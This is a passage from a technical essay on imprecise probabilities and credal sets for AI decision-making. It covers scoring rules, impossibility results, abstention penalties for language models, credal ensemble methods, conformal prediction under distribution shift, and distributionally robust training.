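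A forecaster that minimises its worst expected penalty reports 0.5 whenever its range includes 0.5, so it gives the same answer when it knows nothing as when it knows that the event depends on a fair coin. If the range doesn't include 0.5, the forecaster reports the end nearest to 0.5. The system in the running example, with a range of 0.6 to 0.95, would report 0.6, as it would if it knew that conditions matched in exactly 60% of cases.

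The forecaster could report the whole range instead, but the obvious rules for scoring ranges fail. If the penalty depends on the number in the range closest to the truth, a report of 0 to 1 always gets a perfect score. If it depends on the number furthest from the truth, a range of 0.2 to 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.64 or 0.81, depending on the outcome, while a report of 0.5 gets only 0.25. If it depends on the midpoint, the same range scores no differently from a report of 0.55.

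### Why no ordinary score will do

In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities, provided that scores are real numbers and change continuously with the forecast. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler generalise the result slightly and show that the following assumptions can't all be true:

- **Imprecision.** A belief about a proposition is a set of numbers between 0 and 1.
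- **Quantifiability.** The inaccuracy of a belief is a single non-negative number.
- **Extensionality.** Inaccuracy depends only on the belief and on whether the proposition is true.
- **Continuity.** A small change in the ends of an interval changes its inaccuracy only a little.
- **Admissibility.** If an agent considers one belief rational, it must also consider rational any belief that is at least as accurate whatever the truth is.
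- **Strict immodesty.** A rational agent considers only its own belief rational.

"Rational" here means rational as far as accuracy goes, leaving aside what the evidence supports.

The conflict arises with one proposition. An interval has two ends, so it can change gradually and return to its start by a different route, for instance by raising the lower end, then the upper end, and then lowering them in the same order. Along this loop, the interval's penalty if the proposition is true changes continuously and returns to its initial value, so two different intervals on the loop must have the same penalty in that case. One of them does at least as well as the other if the proposition is false, so it is at least as accurate whatever the truth is. An agent with the other interval then has to consider both rational, which strict immodesty forbids. Single probabilities avoid the problem because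 a point on a line can't return to its start without retracing its path.

In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove a similar result about honest reporting. They first require an honest report to have an expected score at least as good as any other report's under every distribution in the forecaster's set. If a forecaster knows nothing, its set includes both certainty that the event will happen and certainty that it won't, so its honest report of 0 to 1 must score at least as well as every other report, whatever happens. But a forecaster with a credence of exactly 0.7 must also expect to score at least as well by reporting 0.7 as by reporting 0 to 1. Both conditions hold only if the two reports always get the same score. The same reasoning applies to other reports, so only rules that give every forecast the same score meet the requirement.

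### What to give up

Dropping the continuity requirement doesn't help much. The loop of intervals can be arbitrarily small, so the measure would have to jump almost everywhere. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler see no principled reason for that, though they can imagine reasons for an occasional jump, such as when an interval narrows to a single number. Allowing infinite penalties doesn't help either.

Joyce would give up quantifiability, the requirement that accuracy be a single number. On his view, if an agent's credence is indeterminate, perhaps its accuracy is too, so a range from 1/3 to 2/3 should get a set of scores, one for each number in the range. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler reply that precise credences would have the same problem. If Jim is confident that it often rains in Seattle and that Munich is in northern Germany, he is accurate about the first and inaccurate about the second, and how to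 combine the two into one score depends on what he cares about. Joyce could perhaps accept this, but a set of scores often wouldn't show which of two forecasters did better, and a training method usually needs a single number to optimize.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would give up strict immodesty, the requirement that an agent consider its own belief the only rational one. They see no reason for it. If Jules thinks the chance of rain is 0.9 and Jim thinks it is 0.901, neither has to call the other irrational. They require only that an agent consider its own belief rational, since it would be in an odd position if it thought some other belief more accurate.

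This weaker condition allows some useless measures, including one that gives every belief a penalty of 7. To exclude them, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler add modest requirements. If every number in one set is closer to the truth than every number in another, the first set must be more accurate. Adding numbers further from the truth than any already in a set must not make it more accurate, and adding closer ones must not make it less accurate. They also assume that a belief is irrational if another is strictly more accurate whatever the truth is. They prove that any measure meeting all these conditions gives each set the same penalty as some single number between its ends. One such measure uses the midpoint, so it gives complete ignorance (the range from 0 to 1) the same penalty as a precise credence of one half.

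Miriam Schoenfield had reached a related conclusion, that accuracy alone gives no reason to have imprecise credences instead of precise ones. Her argument assumes more about rationality and less about how to measure accuracy.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler agree with her but don't think this counts against imprecision, because the usual argument for imprecision is about the quality of the evidence. In their example, Alison is a historian who knows that President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops, while Bill believes it only because he thinks every nineteenth-century president did. Their beliefs about Arthur are equally accurate, but Alison has much better evidence.

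This seems right about a single belief, but it is less reassuring for designers who want an AI system to track how little it knows, because no score of this kind can give the system a reason to report a range instead of a suitably chosen number within it.

### Telling the forecaster how its forecast will be used

Singh and colleagues think the earlier results leave out the decision-maker who will use the forecast. A forecaster with a range of probabilities often can't tell which report is best, because different distributions in its set rank the reports differently. The decision-maker can resolve this by announcing in advance how it will combine the distributions, for instance by averaging the expected utilities under them or by taking the lowest. It then acts on the forecast and pays the forecaster a fixed fee plus a share of its own payoff.

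Under this arrangement, no report does better than an honest one, but others may do equally well. If the decision-maker acts on the midpoint, reports of 0.2 to 0.9, 0.4 to 0.7 and exactly 0.55 all lead to the same action and the same pay. Singh and colleagues prove that something similar happens with every combining rule that respects unanimity, meaning it never reverses a ranking on which every distribution in the set agrees. These rules include Hurwicz's criterion, which the philosopher Jason Konek has used to build scores for imprecise credences.

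They solve this by telling the forecaster only how likely each combining rule is, then choosing the rule at random after the forecaster has reported. Each rule takes a weighted average of the distributions in the reported set, and every possible weighting can be drawn.

We can see why this works in a simpler version, where the decision-maker tosses a coin after the report to choose whether to act on the low or high end of the reported range. The forecaster receives a Brier penalty on the number the decision-maker uses, and it calculates its expected penalty using the same end of its own range.

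| Report | Expected penalty, low end used | Expected penalty, high end used | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.125 |
| 0.55 | 0.2825 | 0.2125 | 0.2475 |

The forecaster now does best by reporting both ends of its range honestly, because changing either end would raise the penalty it expects when the decision-maker uses that end.

This gets around the impossibility results, but it has two limits. One is that each probability must have a different best action. A decision-maker that can only proceed or defer will act the same way on 0.8 and 0.9, so its payoff gives the forecaster no reason to prefer either report.

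The more serious limit is that the forecaster has to evaluate its prospects in the way the decision-maker chooses. It must expect the event with probability 0.2 if the coin lands one way and 0.9 if it lands the other, even though the coin has no effect on the event. A forecaster that judges the whole arrangement by its own worst case won't do this. An honest report has a worst expected penalty of 0.405, while reporting 0.5 for both ends guarantees a penalty of 0.25, so the forecaster again reports a single number instead of its range.

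Training an AI system directly on this score would probably have a similar effect. The coin doesn't affect how often real outcomes occur, so the average penalty would be lowest when both ends of the range equalled the frequency in the training data. Singh and colleagues leave the use of their score in machine learning to future work.

### Comparing agents by their winnings

Another way to test an imprecise agent is to see how well it does when it acts. In *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) have simulated agents bet on a coin of unknown bias rather than score their accuracy. In each game, an agent sees four more tosses and then bets on heads, bets on tails or abstains. A ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands heads has a random price $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and one that pays 1 on tails costs $1-\delta$. Each test runs for 1,000 games with a single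 coin, whose chance of heads is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

The precise agent started by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. The imprecise agent started with a range of credences in heads from 0.01 to 0.99. It chose by Hurwicz's criterion with a weight of three quarters on the best case, the imprecise rule that had done best in earlier tests. The imprecise agent did about as well as the precise agent when the coin was fair or moderately biased, but worse when the coin was strongly biased.

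For example, suppose the chance of heads is 0.9, the agents have seen eight heads in nine tosses, and a ticket on heads costs 0.7. The precise agent's credence in heads is about 0.82, so it buys the ticket, which is worth 0.2 more than it costs. The imprecise agent's credences in heads still range from about 0.08 to 0.98. It puts most of the weight on the best case, so it values a bet on tails at 0.39 and a bet on heads at 0.06. It therefore bets on tails, and its true expected loss is 0.2. An agent using maximin expected utility would have abstained.

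A wide range of probabilities represents the agent's initial ignorance better than a narrow one, but the agent then wins less. Peden and colleagues call this the ambiguity dilemma. They tried to speed up learning with a rule called Alpha Cut, which drops any distribution that gave the evidence less than 75% of the highest probability given by any distribution in the set. The agent's winnings didn't improve significantly, and the rule introduced new faults. After a single toss that landed heads, the agent ruled out a fair coin. In a variant of the game, it would pay 0.6 for a ticket on heads and 0.6 for a ticket on tails, although the two together are worth exactly 1.

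One imprecise agent did match the precise one. It started with a range of 0 to 1 and narrowed it using confidence intervals, which an unusually lenient setting kept short. The paper calls this method "Calibration", a term that here refers to a way of forming a range rather than to agreement with frequencies. An agent that uses it can still accept a sequence of bets that guarantees a loss, unless it considers its earlier choices.

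The dilemma is a useful warning that a wide range, though cautious, has drawbacks. But the contest suits the precise agent unusually well. That agent knows that each coin has a fixed bias and that the tosses are independent, so one of its hypotheses is exactly true. The imprecise agent's poor results also depend on the set it starts with. The distributions at the ends of that set count for as much as 100 imaginary tosses, so nine real tosses barely change them. The simulations didn't include a coin that changed after training, which would be closer to distribution shift.

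### What calibration means for a set

A single confidence level is calibrated if claims made at that level are true about that often. If a forecaster says $q$ on a group of occasions and the event happens with frequency $f$, the average Brier penalty is $(q-f)^2 + f(1-f)$, so moving $q$ closer to $f$ always lowers it.

The simplest calibration test for a range requires the observed frequency to fall inside it. If a system gives a range of 0.6 to 0.95 on 1,000 occasions, the range passes if conditions match on 700 of them and fails if they match on only 500. A range of 0 to 1 always passes, so a useful test also has to measure how wide the ranges are.

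A range can also pass a calibration test because errors cancel out. Suppose conditions match 45% of the time in half of the cases and 95% of the time in the other half. The overall frequency is 70%, inside the range, although the range is wrong for half of the cases. Testing smaller groups would reveal this, but chance affects small groups more. With 25 cases and a true rate of 60%, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

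A good record does not by itself show that a range is too wide. If a system was right 90% of the time on every familiar task, raising the bottom of its range from 0.6 could still be a mistake, because the lower figure may allow for conditions that the test didn't include. A test can show that a range is too narrow for the cases tested, but showing that it is too wide requires an argument about how similar future cases will be to those.

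For precise forecasts, better scores and better calibration tend to go together. Singh and colleagues describe work by Christian Fröhlich and Robert Williamson which found that the two do not always go together for imprecise forecasts. If the worst-case forecaster's range is 0.2 to 0.9 and the event happens 85% of the time, the range is calibrated in the simple sense. But the forecaster minimises its worst expected penalty by reporting a single probability of 0.5, which is far from the frequency.

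A more demanding test would check each case separately, but a single outcome doesn't show how probable it was. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) avoids this problem by using a larger model as the reference. The method gives a small model a credal set and uses conformal prediction to make the set large enough to contain the larger model's distribution with high probability. Since the larger model produces a full distribution for every input, a tester can count how often the small model's set contains it.

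This makes the test much more precise, but the guarantee depends on how accurate the reference is. If the larger model gives a probability of 0.9 when the true frequency is 0.6, a set from 0.85 to 0.95 passes even though it excludes the true frequency. The two models may well make the same mistake if they learned from similar data. Huang also reduces each set to a single predictive distribution, using a method that gives the midpoint of the range when there are only two possible answers. An ordinary calibration test on that distribution can show whether the midpoint is reliable, but the result doesn't depend on how wide the set was.

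### Language models that can decline to answer

Many tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that wants a high score should then always guess. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this encourages models to state falsehoods with confidence, and propose a penalty for errors. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a threshold that the question states. A model with credence $c$ in its answer expects

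$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{c-t}{1-t}$$

points from giving it, so answering pays only if $c$ is above $t$. The penalty is 1 point when $t$ is 0.5, 3 points when it is 0.75 and 9 points when it is 0.9.

The rule is clear for a model with a single credence, but not for one with a range. Suppose $t$ is 0.75 and the model's credence in its answer runs from 0.65 to 0.95. At the midpoint, 0.8, answering is worth 0.2 points, so a model that averages over its range answers. At the lower end, answering is worth −0.4 points, so a model that maximises its lower expectation abstains. Under minimax regret the model answers, because it could lose at most 0.4 points by answering and miss out on as many as 0.8 by abstaining. Permissive rules allow the model either to answer or to abstain.

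Testing a model at one threshold therefore gives us little evidence about why it abstained. It may have a wide range of probabilities, or a precise credence of 0.74. We learn more by testing it at many thresholds. Multiplying all the points by $1-t$ leaves the best choice unchanged and turns each question into an offer to buy, at a price of $t$, a ticket worth 1 if the answer is right. A model with a precise credence of 0.8 buys the ticket at any price below 0.8. If the price is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the model's average result is a term that depends only on whether the answer was right, minus half the Brier penalty.

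If models can sell the ticket as well as buy it, the precise model sells at any price above 0.8. A model that judges each offer by its worst case buys only below 0.65 and sells only above 0.95, so its choices reveal both ends of its range.

The model's choices to buy or sell at different prices reveal its range of probabilities only if it decides after seeing each price. If it must choose a plan for all the prices in advance, and picks the one with the highest lower expectation, gains at some prices offset losses at others. Its best plan is then to buy below 0.65 and sell above it, as if its credence were exactly 0.65. Committing to a plan in advance keeps a worst-case agent from paying to avoid free evidence, but here it also hides how uncertain the agent is.

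Reward-based training similarly pushes a model towards a single number. If the model's answers to some type of question are right 80% of the time, buying is profitable on average at any price below 0.8, and selling is profitable at any price above it. A model that abstains across a range of prices misses those profits, so training on such questions should teach it to stop abstaining.

This works well until the questions change. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on its training questions and learns to answer whenever $t$ is 0.75, earning an average of 0.8 points per question. If it is right only 65% of the time on unfamiliar questions and can't tell them apart from the familiar ones, it will keep answering and lose an average of 0.4 points per question. The penalty rewards abstaining when confidence is low, but training on familiar questions alone doesn't make the model less confident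 on unfamiliar questions where it is less accurate.

Huang trains image classifiers with unlabeled, unfamiliar images added to the training data, and teaches them to be less confident about those images. This makes unfamiliar images easier to detect, but it can make the classifier's confidence less accurate on familiar ones. Huang therefore adds a mechanism that withholds a decision when the predicted gap between confidence and accuracy is large. The experiments used two standard image collections, CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and TinyImageNet as the unfamiliar data. Good results on such a pair are encouraging, but a system in use may face kinds of unfamiliar input that nobody thought to include.

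Abstaining also does less harm if another system can take over. Huang tested another method on image classification and question answering, in which a small model answers when its decision is likely to match a larger model's and passes on the other cases, so only a fraction of the inputs need the larger model. The guarantee concerns agreement with the larger model, so it offers little protection when the larger model is confidently wrong.

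## Where the set of plausible probabilities comes from

The running example assumed that the probability of a match lay between 0.6 and 0.95. A real system has to construct its range, and every rule for acting on that range depends on how it was constructed. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, note that machine-learning researchers have no agreed way to construct credal sets. Existing methods respond to different things, such as randomness in training, a choice of priors, a shortage of data or a record of past errors.

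### Disagreement among models

The simplest method is to train the same network several times from different random starting points. If ten networks produce probabilities from 0.7 to 0.9 for a disease, the system uses that range. With more than two classes, it can keep every distribution in which each class's probability falls within that class's range, or only the mixtures of the ten predictions, which form a smaller set.

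The true probability may lie outside this range, because the networks all learned from the same data and can make the same mistake. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue that disagreement among the networks mainly reflects randomness in training.

CreDRO uses a form of distributionally robust optimisation to train each network for a different degree of distribution shift. One network learns from every example in a batch. The others learn only from the examples with the highest losses, with the smallest share being the worst half of the batch, because hard examples may resemble cases that become common later.

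The worst half is a default setting, not an estimate of how much conditions will change. Wang and colleagues avoid smaller fractions because training can become unstable. At 30%, a network would learn from only 38 examples in a batch of 128. Because the method only reweights existing examples, it also can't represent a kind of case missing from the training data.

Human annotators can also disagree. Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, build sets from the annotators' labels. If 70% of annotators call an image a cat, the set contains every distribution that gives "cat" a probability of at least 0.7. They train a classifier with two outputs, one for the least favourable distribution in each set and one for the most favourable, and measure uncertainty by the gap between the outputs. Their theoretical guarantee assumes that each set contains the true distribution.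 This assumption is doubtful when there are few annotators, because if all five say "cat", the set contains only the distribution that gives "cat" a probability of 1, just as it would if five hundred out of five hundred said so.

### Sets of priors

A Bayesian version starts with many priors and updates each on the same data. Suppose an event hasn't happened in $k$ trials, and each prior counts as two imaginary trials in which the event happened between zero and two times. The updated probabilities run from 0 to $2/(k+2)$, so the upper end is 0.29 after five trials and 0.04 after fifty. If each prior counted as ten imaginary trials, the upper end would be 0.67 after five trials and 0.17 after fifty.

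The set contains the right Bayesian answer if the priors it started from include the right one, but it may not contain the true frequency. It is also hard to say which priors are reasonable for a neural network. Löhr and colleagues tested a method that combines ten Bayesian networks, whose priors spread the weights by different amounts. The paper that introduced the method doesn't list its priors, so Löhr and colleagues used the ones a software library suggests.

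### Likelihood cuts

A likelihood cut needs no prior. Like the Alpha Cut rule in Peden and colleagues' betting simulations, it keeps only the hypotheses that explain the data nearly as well as the best one does. If $L(h)$ is the probability that hypothesis $h$ gives to the data, the cut at level $\alpha$ keeps each $h$ for which

$$\frac{L(h)}{\max_{h'} L(h')} \ge \alpha.$$

Take the event that hasn't happened in $k$ trials. If its probability is $p$, the chance of this record is $(1-p)^k$. The best fit is $p = 0$, which gives the record a probability of 1. Keeping every value at least 5% as likely as the best fit therefore means keeping every $p$ with $(1-p)^k \ge 0.05$, or

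$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/k}.$$

If no events occur, the upper bound on their probability is about 0.45 after five trials and 0.06 after fifty. If the true probability were above the bound, the chance of seeing no events would be less than 5%.

The choice of $\alpha$ makes a large difference. The last column below uses a standard large-sample result, Wilks' theorem, to estimate how often the range would contain a single unknown probability that isn't close to 0 or 1.

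| Cut | Upper bound, 5 trials | Upper bound, 50 trials | Contains the truth, with plenty of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.06 | about 99% of the time |
| 15% | 0.32 | 0.04 | about 95% |
| 95% | 0.01 | 0.001 | about 25% |

Nobody can search through every setting of a neural network's weights that fits the training data well enough to pass the cut. One could train an ensemble of networks that each fit well enough, but this takes a lot of computation, and the members tend to cluster near the best fit. Hofman and colleagues instead train one network and distort its predictions, a method they call decalibration. They raise or lower the network's raw score for one class by the same amount on every training example, until the fit to the training data falls to the cut. Applying the largest shift in each direction to a new case then gives the two ends of its probability interval.

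The method needs no retraining, so it works on large models that other methods can't handle. Its weakness is that the shift is the same for every input. Adding a constant to a class's score multiplies the odds of that class by a fixed factor. If the data allow a factor of 2 in either direction, a prediction of 0.5 gets a range of 0.33 to 0.67, but a prediction of 0.99 gets a range of only 0.98 to 0.995. A confident but wrong prediction about an unfamiliar image will therefore get a narrow range.

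### Sets that depend on nearby data

Löhr and colleagues, some of whom also worked on decalibration, make the cut locally. Their method, CreWare, compares a new case with the training examples that resemble it, using the network's embeddings, the lists of numbers with which it represents its inputs. Each training example gets a weight between 0 and 1 that falls as its embedding gets further from the new one. Adding up the weights for a class $k$ gives its evidence $e_k(x)$, and adding up the classes gives the total, $e(x)$. The best local estimate is $\hat{p}_k = e_k(x)/e(x)$. The set then contains every distribution $p$ with

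$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat{p}\,\|\,p) \le \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{e(x)},$$

where KL is relative entropy. In practice the method uses the range this gives for each class.

The total evidence from nearby examples, $e(x)$, acts as the number of trials. For a class with no nearby examples, the upper bound is $1 - \alpha^{1/e(x)}$, the same formula as for an event that never happened. At the 95% cut ($\alpha = 0.95$), the bound is 0.001 when the total evidence is 50, 0.05 when it is 1, and 0.40 when it is 0.1. The set is therefore narrow except where there are almost no data.

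To test this, Löhr and colleagues trained a network on images of blood cells and then corrupted the test images in 11 ways at five levels of severity. As the corruption got worse, accuracy fell and the new sets grew substantially, while the sets from six other methods, including CreDRO and decalibration, barely grew. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10, a collection of everyday images.

They also tested whether the sets could be used to distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The score is the chance that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, CreWare scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on four unfamiliar collections, compared with 0.91 to 0.97 for the best rival on each. The gap was much larger for the network trained on blood cells. On breast ultrasound images, CreWare scored 0.98 and no rival scored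 above 0.10, which means the rivals usually gave the familiar blood cell images a higher uncertainty than the ultrasound images.

The main score in these tests is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy (a measure of randomness) in the set. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* criticises this score for having no clear meaning of its own. CreWare still came first on CIFAR-10 when Löhr and colleagues used the average width of the intervals instead.

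CreDRO did no better than an ordinary ensemble in these tests, and the two had nearly identical scores on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues, however, report that CreDRO consistently beats rival methods. Each team was testing its own method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

It is also unclear what such tests measure, since an unfamiliar image may be easy to classify. CreWare does not protect against concept shift either, because the nearby training examples would all support the old answer. It also depends on the embeddings. If the network represents a new kind of object the same way as an old one, the evidence will look plentiful and the set will be narrow. Löhr and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation, and say that whether their sets can have a formal guarantee remains open.

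### Combining the set with the worst tail

To guard against rare disasters as well as against having the wrong distribution, Löhr and colleagues combine their set with conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst fraction $\tau$ of cases. If $\tau$ is 10% and there are 100 losses, this is the average of the ten largest. Their rule picks the action $a$ that solves

$$\min_a\;\max_{q \in Q_x}\; E_q\big[(\ell(a, Y) - v)_+\big],$$

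where $Q_x$ is the credal set for case $x$, $\ell(a,Y)$ is the loss from action $a$ when the outcome is $Y$, and $(z)_+$ is $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Losses below the threshold $v$ don't count. The method sets $v$ on held-out data, so that only about a fraction $\tau$ of losses exceed it. If $\tau$ is 100%, the rule becomes maximin expected utility. If the set has one member, only the caution about the tail remains.

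On corrupted tissue images, the combination matched or beat the alternatives on tail loss at every level of corruption. Its average performance was slightly worse than theirs when corruption was light and better when corruption was heavy.

The researchers also simulated a hospital deciding whether to send patients home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis incurs a loss of 20. Some septic patients have unusual symptoms, and the training data include only about 6 of the roughly 120 such cases that would normally appear. An ordinary network had an average loss of 1.63, and 10.2 in the worst tail. The new method raised the average loss to 1.97 but cut the tail loss to 6.7. Using the same rule with an ensemble's set also reduced the tail loss, but the average loss was about three times as high because it sent nearly everyone to intensive care.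 With 30 unusual cases in the training data instead of 6, the ensemble did slightly better than the new method.

In a driving task, a simulated car can reach its goal by a short route or a long detour. The short route crosses three hazardous squares, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so it crashes in about 27% of drives. The short route still has a higher average reward, 20.4 compared with 14 for the detour. The agent has to plan from past records, in which each hazardous square appears between 1 and 50 times and each safe square 1,000 times.

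An agent that maximised its estimated average reward nearly always took the short route. A second agent guarded against the worst tenth of outcomes but trusted the crash rates in the records. It also took the short route when there were few observations, because it treated a square with no recorded crashes as perfectly safe. The agent with a credal set took the detour every time and never crashed. After eight observations without a crash, it still allowed for a crash probability of up to 21% per square. On a larger map with rarer crashes, it was again safe from the first observation, while the agent without a set needed about 167 observations of each hazardous square to be safe.

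The set of plausible probabilities prevents crashes while data are scarce, but later the tail rule prevents them. An agent that knew the 10% crash rate and maximised its lowest expected reward would take the short route.

The result also depends on good data about the detour. If every square had appeared only eight times in the data, with no crashes, the worst-case crash probability would be about 81% on the short route and over 99% on the detour, because the detour crosses more squares. A worst-case rule based on the set alone would then favour the dangerous route. Ellsberg observed that worst-case rules favour familiar practices, and in this task the familiar option happened to be the safe one.

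### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does come with a guarantee, but it produces a set of possible answers instead of a set of probabilities. The usual version starts with a trained model and some labelled cases held out from training, called the calibration set. It then takes three steps:

1. Give each calibration case a score for how badly the model did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer.
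2. For 90% coverage with 99 calibration cases, find the 90th smallest score.
3. For a new case, keep every answer whose score is no higher than that.

If the threshold is 0.7, for instance, the set contains every answer the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. The score of the new case's right answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The set therefore contains the right answer at least 90% of the time, however bad the model is, though a worse model produces larger sets.

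Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, show how such sets relate to worst-case decisions. They consider an agent that picks an action and names a utility $\nu(x)$ for each case. The agent must achieve at least that utility in a fraction $1-\alpha$ of cases, and it wants the average $\nu(x)$ to be as high as possible.

Suppose the agent knows only that its sets contain the right answer with probability $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is below one half. Kiyani and colleagues prove that its best policy, judged by the least favourable distribution consistent with that coverage, is to choose

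$$\max_a \min_{y \in C(x)} u(a,y),$$

where $C(x)$ is the set of answers for case $x$. They also prove that an agent with full knowledge of the distribution could do no better than apply this rule to well-designed sets. For this particular goal, replacing the probabilities with a set loses nothing.

They tested the method on chest X-rays. They gave taking no action a utility of 10 for a healthy patient and 0 for one with COVID-19, and further tests 4 and 8. If the model gives a 70% chance that the patient is healthy and a 30% chance of COVID-19, no action has an expected utility of 7 and tests have 5.2. But if the set includes both healthy and COVID-19, the worst case is 0 for no action and 4 for tests, so the agent orders tests. In the experiment, maximising expected utility led to no action for over 60% of COVID-19 patients. The new method reduced this to under 10%, and average utility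 fell by less than 5%.

Unlike maximin expected utility, the rule ignores anything outside the set, however bad. Suppose the probability that conditions match those of training is known to be 0.95, and the system's floor has to hold in only 90% of cases. The system can then leave a mismatch out of the set and proceed, and it would do the same if the loss from a mismatch were 20,000 instead of 20. Coverage is also an average over cases, so 90% coverage could mean 100% for the easier four fifths and only 50% for the rest.

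### When conformal coverage fails

The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that reordering the cases would not change their joint probability. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that violations are common and can make the sets misleading. If the hard cases in the example above rose from a fifth to three fifths of the total and nothing else changed, coverage would fall from 90% to 70%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes this effect and its opposite, in which a larger share of easy cases makes coverage higher than necessary. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that in medical imaging, a change in how common each disease is can be enough to break the guarantee.

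The size of the failure is hard to predict. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) studied eight supply-chain prediction tasks through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The models were trained on data from before February 2020, calibrated on data from February to July, and tested on later data. Against a 90% target, coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and 77.1 in another. Standard shift detectors flagged all eight tasks, so their alarms didn't distinguish the harmless shifts from the disastrous ones.

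Models that relied heavily on one input tended to fail worst, so developers can check for this reliance before deployment. But coverage barely fell on one task despite such reliance, and the pattern was much weaker for model types other than the one Lee mainly studied.

Developers can recalibrate if they have fresh labelled data from the new conditions, but with only unlabelled data they need assumptions about the shift. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) derives a minimum level of coverage when the shift is limited. It also proposes a repair that uses the model's own guesses as labels, which recovers some of the lost coverage but makes the prediction sets larger.

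### Does the choice of set bring back the arbitrariness?

Advocates of credal sets first argued for them on the grounds that a single probability is more precise than the evidence supports. But to build the set, someone still has to choose the cutoff, the priors or the target coverage, and the agent's action can depend on that choice.

Suppose conditions matched those of training in 18 of 20 similar deployments. If the system keeps every probability whose likelihood is at least 95% of the best fit's, its range starts at 0.88. Under maximin expected utility it proceeds, because 0.88 is above the threshold of 0.767. If the cutoff is 15% instead, the range starts at 0.72 and the system defers. The choice changes at a cutoff of about 30%, and the deployment record gives no reason to set the cutoff above or below that.

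A precise Bayesian could fairly say that this is worse than choosing a prior. A Bayesian who started with a uniform prior would now have a credence of 19/22, or about 0.86, and would proceed. To defer, they would need a prior equivalent to having already seen about four deployments, all mismatches.

Both cuts come from Löhr and colleagues, who use 95% for detecting unfamiliar images and for the hospital, and 15% for driving. After eight observations of each hazardous square without a crash, raising the driving cut from 15% to 95% would lower the upper bound on the crash probability from 21% to 0.6%. Even in the worst case the set allows, the short route's average reward in its worst tenth of drives would then be about 24, compared with about 14 for the detour, so the agent would take the short route. The agent's perfect safety record therefore depends partly on the cut its designers chose.

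Defenders of sets have two good replies. First, the choice of cut matters less as evidence accumulates. If conditions had matched in 180 of 200 deployments, the system would proceed at any cut above about seven in a million. Second, developers can check how often the ranges a cut produces contain the truth. With enough data, a 15% cut should produce ranges that do so about 95% of the time, and developers can choose it once for many tasks instead of choosing a new prior for each.

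Both replies depend on the record being relevant. Someone still has to decide which deployments count as similar, and CreWare requires a similar decision about how quickly an example's weight falls with distance. If conditions have changed in a way the data don't show, collecting more of the old data will narrow the range around the wrong value.

Using a set of probabilities therefore still requires an arbitrary choice. Developers choose how implausible a probability must be before the agent ignores it, rather than how likely something is. That seems an improvement when the same action is best for any reasonable cutoff. When the best action varies across reasonable cutoffs, developers should at least report the cutoff at which it changes, because readers can't tell from a range such as 0.72 to 0.98 whether a slightly different cutoff would have reversed the decision.

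## Training for conditions that are not known in advance

A system can apply a worst-case rule to a credal set only if it computes such a set when it acts, and most neural networks don't. Because training determines how these networks respond, some researchers apply the rule during training instead. Developers choose a set of conditions the system might face, and the training procedure searches for a model that performs acceptably in all of them. The finished model can then act without a credal set.

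Such a model is in effect a complete plan, chosen before any evidence arrives. It therefore avoids the inconsistencies of an agent that picks a new worst case after each observation, but it protects only against conditions that the developers allowed for.

### Minimising the worst expected loss

Let $\theta$ stand for a model's adjustable parameters and $\ell(\theta; z)$ for its loss on an example $z$. Ordinary training, which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation, looks for the $\theta$ with the lowest average loss on the training data. Distributionally robust optimisation instead solves

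$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\;E_Q[\ell(\theta; z)],$$

where $\mathcal{Q}$ is a set of data distributions. This is maximin expected utility with losses in place of utilities, applied once to the choice of a model.

Suppose 95% of the training data come from one group and 5% from another, and training could produce either of two models.

| Model | Loss on large group | Loss on small group | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
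|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.205 | 0.3 |

Ordinary training selects the first model, and the worst-group criterion selects the second. The second has the lower average loss only if the small group makes up more than a seventh of the cases in deployment, so the choice depends on how much the mix of groups might change after training.

Developers can define the set in several ways, and *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes the standard ones. A divergence ball contains every distribution $Q$ that is close enough to the training distribution $P$:

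$$E_P\left[\phi\!\left(\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)}\right)\right] \le \rho.$$

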